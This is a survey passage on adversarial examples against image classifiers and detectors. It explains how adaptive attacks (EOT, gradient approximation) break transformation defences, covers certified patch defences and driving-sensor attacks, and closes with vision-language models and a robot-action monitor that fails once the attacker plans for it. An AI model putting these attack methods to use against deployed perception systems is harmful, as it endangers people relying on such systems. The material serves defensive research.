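
Athalye's adversarial cat no longer fooled the classifier once it was enlarged by 0.2%, so an obvious defence is to alter every image slightly before classifying it. Two groups tried this on ImageNet classifiers in 2017.

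Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared cropping, JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and two methods that rebuild the image. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and computes a smooth image that roughly matches them. Image quilting replaces each small piece with a similar piece from a library of a million clean ones. The attacker had the classifier's parameters but didn't know about the defence. Averaging the predictions for 30 random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of adversarial images, compared with 30 to 40% for the two rebuilding methods. The classifier was 76% accurate on clean images.

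Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each image from 299 pixels wide to a random width of at most 330, then placed it at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 possible patterns. With this defence, Inception v3 misclassified only 2.7% of the clean images it had previously classified correctly. The table shows the defended classifier's accuracy on adversarial versions of such images. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches iteratively for the smallest change that works, while the fast gradient sign method here could change each colour value by at most 10 levels.

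| What the attacker planned for | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed patterns | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Planning for just 21 patterns was enough to weaken the defence a lot. Xie and colleagues thought planning for all of them was "computationally impossible". Their method, combined with a specially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

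But an attacker doesn't need to plan for every pattern. The patterns are all small shifts and enlargements of up to about 10%, so many are nearly identical, and a few random draws at each step are enough to estimate the average gradient. This is EOT with the defender's transformations in place of the camera's. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to reduce the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, with changes of at most 8 levels. They got the chosen wrong label for every image, even when they required the classifier to be wrong in all ten random draws.

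Xie and colleagues found that larger changes of size reduce accuracy on clean images, so adding more randomness is not an easy fix. The thousand EOT images that Athalye and colleagues tested had also survived a wider range of sizes, along with rotation and noise. An object built to fool a moving camera would therefore probably survive this defence without extra work, although neither group tested real objects against it.

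Several of Guo and colleagues' transformations posed a different problem for the attacker, because they have no usable gradient. Reducing colours to 3 bits leaves eight levels, so most small changes to a pixel make no difference to the result and the gradient is zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round this by applying the real transformation $g$ and then computing the gradient as if $g$ had left the image alone:

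$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's loss and $z$ is the transformed image. The approximation works because the transformed image must resemble the original for the classifier to recognise it. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but good enough over many steps. With averaging over the random transformations, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% even with the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences in place.

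### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. By this definition, Guo and colleagues' tests weren't adaptive, and Xie and colleagues' were only partly so.

These two defences were typical. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that appeared at the same conference in 2018 and were presented, without proof, as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise misleading. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

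They also list signs that a test is broken. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who has the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the perturbation budget is unlimited, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. If the results violate any of these rules, the attack probably missed adversarial examples that exist. In Xie and colleagues' table, the one-step method did more damage than the iterative attack, which may be such a sign, though the two attacks measured perturbation size differently.

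Asking authors to run adaptive attacks on their own defences has not solved the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the original authors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. A single attack that no one has thought of yet can still break a defence supported only by experiments.

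### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training did better in the 2018 tests. It changes the model itself, by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. *Obfuscated Gradients* states the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\, \epsilon]^n} \ell(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters.
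- $x$ is a training image with $n$ colour values, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the perturbation, which may change each value by at most $\epsilon$.
- $\ell$ is the loss.

The attacker solves the inner maximisation problem, and the defender solves the outer minimisation problem. In practice, engineers alter each batch of training images to increase the current network's loss, adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeat. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent for the inner problem, which is essentially Kurakin and colleagues' iterative method.

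Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not break this defence beyond what its designers had reported. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 47% with a budget of 8 levels. Several of the other defences fell to 0% at the same budget. But the training takes much longer, because every step includes an attack, and it usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

How well adversarial training works also depends on how strong the training attack is. One 2018 defence converted colours into a stepped code and trained the network against an attack designed for that code. The network was 80% accurate under that attack but only 30% accurate under a stronger one, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the code.

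The model also learns to resist only the kind of change it sees in training. With a budget of 8 levels, the inner attack never produces anything like a printed patch, which can change some pixels by 255 levels and leave the others unchanged, so the training objective does not reward the network for ignoring such a patch.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that adversarial training with small pixel changes and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, had limited effect against three of the best-known physical attacks. They then changed the attack used in training so that it places a small rectangle somewhere in the image and optimises its contents. Networks trained this way were highly robust against all three attacks, even though real stickers are not always rectangular. *PBCAT*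 (2025) applies patch-based training to object detectors.

### Two rounds of masking

Adversarial training can't rule out that a stronger attack will succeed, but a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits changes the output. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents the best-known certified defence against patches, which works with any image classifier. It assumes that the attacker can put one square patch anywhere in the image, with any content, up to a size the defender chooses.

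If the defender knew where the patch was, it would be enough to cover it with a grey or black square and classify the rest. PatchCleanser instead uses a set of masks large and close enough together that at least one must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. A mask $m$ pixels wide that moves $s$ pixels at a time can cover any patch of width

$$p \le m - s + 1.$$

For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, six positions in each direction require masks 64 pixels wide, spaced at most 33 pixels apart. That makes 36 masks. The method then works as follows:

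1. Put each mask on the image in turn and classify the 36 results.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, list every mask that gave a label different from the most common one.
4. Keep a listed mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify the results.
5. If all 36 of these labels agree, return that label. If not, discard the listed mask and try the next.
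6. If no listed mask passes, return the most common label from the first step.

Suppose the image shows a dog, and the classifier labels the clean image "dog" under every possible pair of masks. An attacker adds a patch that makes the classifier output "cat". At least one mask hides the whole patch. With that mask applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the classifier outputs "dog". The 36 labels therefore can't all be "cat".

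If "cat" is the most common label, the list includes the mask that hides the patch. That mask passes because, with the patch hidden, adding any second mask still gives "dog". A listed mask with a wrong label can't pass, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back "dog". If "dog" is the most common label, every listed mask gives a wrong label and fails for the same reason, so the method falls back on "dog". An attacker who knows all of this, including the classifier's parameters, still can't change the answer.

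The proof applies only to images that the classifier gets right under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in this case. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. With a Vision Transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet images. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. No adaptive attack within the limits can push accuracy on the test set below 62.1%, so they didn't need to run one. Classifying so many copies is the slowest part and took about 0.67 seconds per image.

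### Five years of certificates

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved little since. The table compares defences that return a label, for patches covering about 2% of the image. PatchGuard was the best of the earlier methods, MSGreedyCutout trains a classifier to cope with masks, and PatchCURE is a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) gives a stronger kind of guarantee.

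| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard (2021) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout (2023) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5%, with only one round of masking. But its theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the final vote is correct. In the main tests, at least six masks cover any patch. When the labels disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the most common label. This rule would fail if a patch left the right label in seven masked images and one wrong label in all the others. The theorems don't rule out such a patch, so the 75.5% doesn't belong in the same table.

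MRCert addresses a practical weakness of the older certificates. PatchCleanser's check starts from a clean image with a known label, which is available in the laboratory but not to a car on the road. If the classifier's own label is used instead, an image that already contains a working patch always fails the check, because the mask that hides the patch changes the label. By testing combinations of up to four masks, MRCert can certify some images that are already under attack. In a test with digital patches of 32 by 32 pixels on 500 ImageNet images, it certified 24.8% and PatchCURE certified none. However, fewer clean images pass MRCert's stricter check, as the table shows.

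Road signs are much harder to certify than ImageNet photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser, used with two ordinary classifiers, certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of German road-sign images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. This may be partly because a mask that hides one digit of a speed limit can remove the only difference between two signs. Training the classifiers on masked images raised the certified figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. These certified figures hold for any patch within the certificate's limits. The paper also tested the defence against actual adversarial patches, but only digital ones aimed at the undefended classifiers, and found accuracies of 80.9% and 85.7%.

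Certification is easier if the system only has to raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below clean accuracy on three datasets, one of them road signs. But an attacker who knows that any suspicious patch triggers an alarm can trigger it on purpose, and a driverless car then has to decide what to do without a label.

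Object detectors need their own defences against patches, because a patch can hide an object that it doesn't touch. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which masks different parts of the image and runs the detector on each version. It can certify that no patch within the defence's limits will hide a given object, and it reduces performance on clean images by about 1%.

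### Attacks outside the proof

A patch certificate holds for printed patches as well as digital ones, because it allows any pixel values inside the patch. Its limits on the size and number of patches are harder to enforce in physical settings. The same sticker covers more of the image as the camera approaches, so the defender has to plan for the closest view. When Xiang and colleagues allowed larger patches, certified accuracy fell to 46.1% at 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and to 20.5% at 112 by 112 pixels. The usual test uses patches covering 2% of the image, which is small compared with the 10% or so that Brown and colleagues' toaster patch needed to work reliably.

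Overestimating the patch size is safer than underestimating it. An overestimate lowers certified accuracy gradually and barely affects clean accuracy, but if the patch is larger than estimated, no mask may fully cover it, and the proof no longer applies.

Certified accuracy also depends on the number and shape of the patches. On 500 test images, it was 63.2% for one square covering 2% of the image but 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each, because the defender has to hide both at once. It was 68.2% for a single 1% square and 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area. Defending against Eykholt and colleagues' pairs of stickers would require the two-patch version. A thin border, like the one Żołna and colleagues put around their images, covers few pixels, but any single rectangular mask that hid it would hide the whole picture.

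These proofs don't extend to camouflage, because a mask that hid the pattern on a wrapped car would also hide the car, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise. The same problem arises with projected light, which can fall across most of an object, and with dots on a lens, which tint broad areas of every image. A defender could in principle assume a different limit on the attack, such as a maximum change in brightness, but would then need a different proof.

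### Finding and removing patches

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look for the patch, paint over it and run the detector on the result. The methods differ mainly in what they look for. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi looks for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict. SAC, PAD and NAPGuard use additional models to outline or detect patches, and NutNet uses a generative model to find parts of the image that don't look like ordinary data.

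In August 2025, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared eleven defences under the same conditions, using 94 patches made with 13 attacks on 11 person detectors. The table gives the detectors' average precision for people wearing digital patches. The last column shows each defence's worst result across all patches and detectors.

| Defence | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|
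| None | 30.7% | not reported |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% |

The best methods undo much of the damage on average, but the worst results matter more for security because an attacker can choose the patch. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so locating patches accurately doesn't guarantee the best protection. The quality of the repaired image probably matters as much as finding the patch's exact outline.

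Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to remove. According to the benchmark paper, this is because they differ so much from the patches the defences were trained on, not because of fine, high-frequency detail, as many researchers had believed. Training on the benchmark's larger collection of patches improved existing defences by about 15% in average precision.

The same study tested defences on phone photographs of printed patches. They did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light. The study tested adaptive attacks separately, and these could "substantially bypass existing defenses". Defences that have complex or random components, or that rely on properties common to all patches, held up relatively well.

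An adaptive attacker can add a penalty to the attack's loss for whatever the defence detects. Against LGS, for example, the patch has to be smooth as well as effective. This requirement may weaken the patch, so the defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. The defence also has to leave harmless objects alone, such as road signs, which are also small, high-contrast and designed to stand out.

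Textures are another gap in testing. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors know, researchers had tested all earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches. Removing a pattern that covers a whole coat or car would remove most of the visual information the detector needs.

### Comparing cameras, models and moments

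A defender can also check whether different outputs contradict each other. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. A car that appears in only one of the two outputs may indicate an attack. *AD²* trains a classifier to detect inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views and between two successive moments.

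Consistency checks should work best against an attack that succeeds in one view and fails in the next. But an object made with EOT can produce the same wrong answer from all three cameras, frame after frame. An attacker can also optimise against a detector and a segmentation model at once, as Liu and colleagues did for their car camouflage. A fair test of a consistency check therefore needs an attacker who optimises for answers that agree with each other as well as being wrong.

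Lidar can detect a camouflaged car that a camera misses, but it can't check the camera's reading of a road sign, a lane marking or the colour of a traffic light. Checks over time can protect against missed signs, as sign memory does in some commercial cars, but they may also preserve a false sign.

Attackers can also target the data used for cross-checking. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies attackers who tamper with the timing of sensor data, so that the system combines a camera image with a lidar scan from a different moment. A constant delay is fairly easy to detect, but random delays look much like ordinary timing errors. The paper warns that detectors trained on a limited set of delays may fail against adaptive attackers. It suggests that the car respond to sensor disagreement by slowing down, leaving more space or reducing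 its autonomy, but an attacker could also trigger these responses by causing false alarms.

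## What robust adversarial examples show about deep vision systems

Most of these defences try to block or detect an attack without explaining why the model makes the error. Robust adversarial examples narrow down the possible explanations a little. No two photographs of the 3D-printed turtle had the same pixel values, yet Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in most of them. So that error, unlike the one on Athalye's cat picture, can't have depended on exact pixel values.

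However, robust examples don't explain why classifiers make these errors. EOT finds a pattern that the classifier responds to in the same way across the chosen views, whatever the reason for that response. Researchers have looked for the reason in other experiments, mostly on digital images with faint perturbations.

### The turtle's other labels

Athalye and colleagues report that the turtle's most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The classifier often labeled the baseball, whose target was "espresso", as "coffee" or "bakery".

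The other wrong labels are mostly related to guns, which suggests that the texture carried features the network associates with guns in general. If the texture had only pushed the turtle out of its own class, we would expect those labels to be scattered over hundreds of unrelated classes.

This is only suggestive, because related labels could appear for another reason. A classifier's last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the same features, and related classes tend to have similar weights. An attack that raises the score for "rifle" will usually raise the score for "revolver" too, even if the features involved look nothing like a gun to a person. Some of the features may come from the scenes in which people photograph these things, since a holster doesn't look much like a rifle and a bakery doesn't look like an espresso. The data are also limited. Only 47 photographs of the two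 objects got another wrong label, and the researchers don't report how often each label appeared.

### Many small changes added together

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. But it doesn't explain why a network is sensitive to particular patterns, or why separately trained networks are often sensitive to the same ones.

A 2019 experiment suggests that near-linearity alone doesn't explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers trained a network in the ordinary way on altered images, and it was much harder to attack. If the vulnerability came only from how networks add up their inputs, changing the training images should not have helped so much.

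### Predictive features that people do not use

That experiment comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks respond to adversarial patterns because similar patterns in ordinary photographs help predict the label, although people don't notice or use them.

Their definitions are for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attack:

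$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

- $x$ is an image, and the averages are over images and their labels.
- $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use.
- $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers that set how strong the agreement must be.

Suppose $y \cdot f(x)$ averages 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.3 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally.

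Ilyas and colleagues made the altered training images using a network that had already been adversarially trained. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until its internal features in this network matched those of the training image. The result contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. A new network trained on these images did well on both clean and attacked test images. When they made the images using an ordinary network instead, a new network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

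In their second, more surprising experiment, they added a faint perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network gave it a new label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the right labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
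|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks learned to recognise real cats largely from pictures of other things with faint "cat" perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained something that real cats share.

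Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might also slightly strengthen features that people do use, and found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the second row. It can't explain the accuracy in the third row, where every visible feature consistently points to the wrong class and should lower accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore not features in this sense, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially sceptical groups who published comments eventually replicated and extended the results.

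The features account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the mislabelled images, then trained five network designs on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

It is less clear how far this applies to objects like the turtle. A feature that a faint perturbation can reverse may be too fine for a camera to record, or coarse enough to survive being photographed. A direct test would be to use EOT to perturb images towards "rifle", train a network on them with that label, and check whether it recognises real rifles.

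### Texture and shape

If networks use features that people ignore, texture is an obvious candidate. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

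Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a random painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its preference for shape rose to 81%. It also coped better with noise, reduced contrast, and almost every other distortion they tried except blur. However, a network that tolerates random noise can still be easy to attack.

The turtle fits this explanation, since its shape stayed the same and only its surface changed. But texture can't be the full explanation, because Xiao and colleagues' adversarial meshes had a single uniform colour and still fooled two classifiers.

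The claim about texture is disputed. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed images also spread the second object's texture over the background, which gives texture an advantage. The texture patches also contained bits of that object's shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

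They removed one kind of information at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The 20 people in their study kept 76% after the same shuffling. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness seems to depend more on training than on the network's design.

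In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. They measured the damage with

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $J$ is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, computed from simple hand-designed image features. At equal damage by this measure, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping the image, which points back to texture.

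This evidence is inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled pieces with smooth warping, so the gentler distortion may explain part of the reversal. Blur removes some shape along with the texture, and in their check it reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value.

Removing information from ordinary pictures shows what a network must have to recognise them, while mixed images show which cue determines its answer when two conflict. An adversarial object also has conflicting cues, so the original result may be more relevant to the turtle, despite its flaws.

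### Classes that fill the space of images

Other explanations concern geometry. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and changing the noise until the network was confident enough, then estimated in how many directions the samples vary:

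$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, $d$ is 3.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. For real photographs of one class, $d$ was about 10, while for a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, it was about 3,060. If the images that a network calls "cat" extend in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is probably close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower values of $d$, but even the most robust network's was about 250.

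The two correlated quantities are less independent than they look. When a network needs only a small change to become confident, the finished sample is still mostly noise, and noise varies in almost every direction. A high $d$ may therefore partly measure how easy the network is to fool, rather than the reason it is easy to fool.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples can arise from the way networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and a change along one direction also affects other concepts. They showed in small artificial settings that this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would also explain why adversarial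 examples transfer between them. This explanation is compatible with the features account, which concerns the data rather than how networks store it.

### Errors that nobody has to design

Classifiers also fail on ordinary objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of familiar objects in random poses. The classifier misclassified about 97% of the poses, though it recognised the same objects in their usual poses. The error rate depends heavily on the objects and the range of poses. In Athalye and colleagues' simulation, Inception v3 misclassified only about a third of the unaltered views.

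In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom and colleagues only rotated and shifted flat pictures by modest amounts. For most images, they could try many combinations and find one that caused an error, even though a single random combination usually did not.

These results show why fragility under attack isn't the same as poor generalisation. Generalisation is about average accuracy on new images, including unusual ones. Robustness is about the worst case the attacker can find:

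$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[C(t(x))\big], \qquad \text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_t\, C(t(x))\Big]$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $t$ is one of the allowed changes. If, for every image, 1% of the allowed changes fool the classifier, its average accuracy is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Unusual poses are mainly a problem for average accuracy, because most of them cause errors and no search is needed to find one that does, while small rotations are mainly a problem for worst-case accuracy.

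Finding the turtle's adversarial texture took a deliberate search, but once the texture was printed, Inception v3 misclassified the turtle in a typical view. The pose can't explain the error, because Inception v3 recognised the normally painted turtle in every photograph.

### The same images shown to people

If adversarial patterns contain real information about objects, people might also respond to them slightly. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. They report that people did better than chance in all eight experiments. In the first, which used abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects, people picked the machine's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another experiment showed 400 people rendered 3D objects of the same kind as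 the turtle, with three views of each.

A 2020 reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With tighter control over the images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

Other studies tested whether perturbations change people's own answers, rather than whether people can guess a machine's answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that perturbations that transfer well between networks can affect people's answers when they see the image only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. Participants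 saw two versions of the same picture, with changes of 2 to 16 levels, and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, they favoured the version that networks also scored as more cat-like. One experiment used the same perturbation flipped left to right as a control, so the amount of noise alone doesn't explain the effect.

The bias was small, around 0.03 to 0.07 above chance. People and networks evidently share some sensitivity to these patterns, which supports the features account. But the patterns changed the networks' classifications, while a person who leans slightly towards "cat" when forced to choose still sees the original object.

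Adversarial changes to an image sometimes change people's answers as well as the model's. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks, within the usual budget of 8 levels, on an unusually robust classifier. After some of these attacks, both the model and most people called a house a road, or a sea a mountain. Standard tests count these answers as the model's errors, so they can slightly understate the robustness of the best models. But a model that resists attacks doesn't necessarily sort images as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states.

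### Size, training data and reasoning

Larger networks and datasets have improved average accuracy on difficult images. Veerabadran and colleagues note that machines now beat people on some kinds of image noise. Worst-case robustness has improved much less. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude that scale alone has brought little or no robustness.

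Training on images paired with text hasn't removed the weakness either. When Salvatore and colleagues applied their method to CLIP, the images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in over 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. The figure was about the same when the text was a string of random letters.

Scale does help when the training includes attacks. Zaremba and colleagues cite a classifier with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about five billion examples. Its accuracy was 83.9% on clean ImageNet images and 71% under attacks of up to 4 levels. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a version of CLIP from scratch on adversarial images and text from the web, and improved on the previous best robustness on ImageNet by about 20%.

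A newer proposed defense is to let models reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues found that this reduced the success of many text attacks on OpenAI's o1 models almost to zero. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller benefit for images. Adversarial images made for other models fooled a version of o1 in 46% of cases, and still in 39% with the most reasoning tested.

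McDonald and colleagues tested several open models on the same 200 images, with changes of up to 16 levels. The table shows each model's accuracy when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the two larger models from 1,000, so the groups aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
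|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, light adversarial training | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, extensive adversarial training | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models, with 90 and 72 billion parameters, lost more than half their accuracy under attack, and reasoning recovered little of that loss. The model with extensive adversarial training lost no accuracy, although its clean accuracy was lower than the ordinary LLaVA's. These attacks weren't optimised for any of the models in the table, so a white-box attack would do more damage.

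McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models that are already fairly robust, because a model has to perceive the image roughly correctly before it can reason about it. The idea is plausible, but this table supports it only weakly. Under attack, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 for the lightly trained one, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 images. Their better evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that gained significantly from longer reasoning only after adversarial training of its image encoder. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attacks were digital, so the results don't show how a newer model would respond to a printed object.

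The language decoder in a vision-language model can still affect whether an attack succeeds. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports that an attack distorted the image encoder's output by a similar amount for every picture, but the decoder amplified the distortion for some pictures and suppressed it for others. When the decoder suppressed it, the model still described the picture correctly. Testing the image encoder alone would not have revealed this difference.

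Changing how much a robot-control model reasons has so far made little difference to how fragile it is. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) found this in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, which compared three models: one with no reasoning step, one that reasons in text, and one that reasons through repeated internal steps. They also tried to detect attacks by checking whether a robot's actions matched its stated plan. The check looked nearly perfect at first, but did no better than chance once the attacker planned for it.
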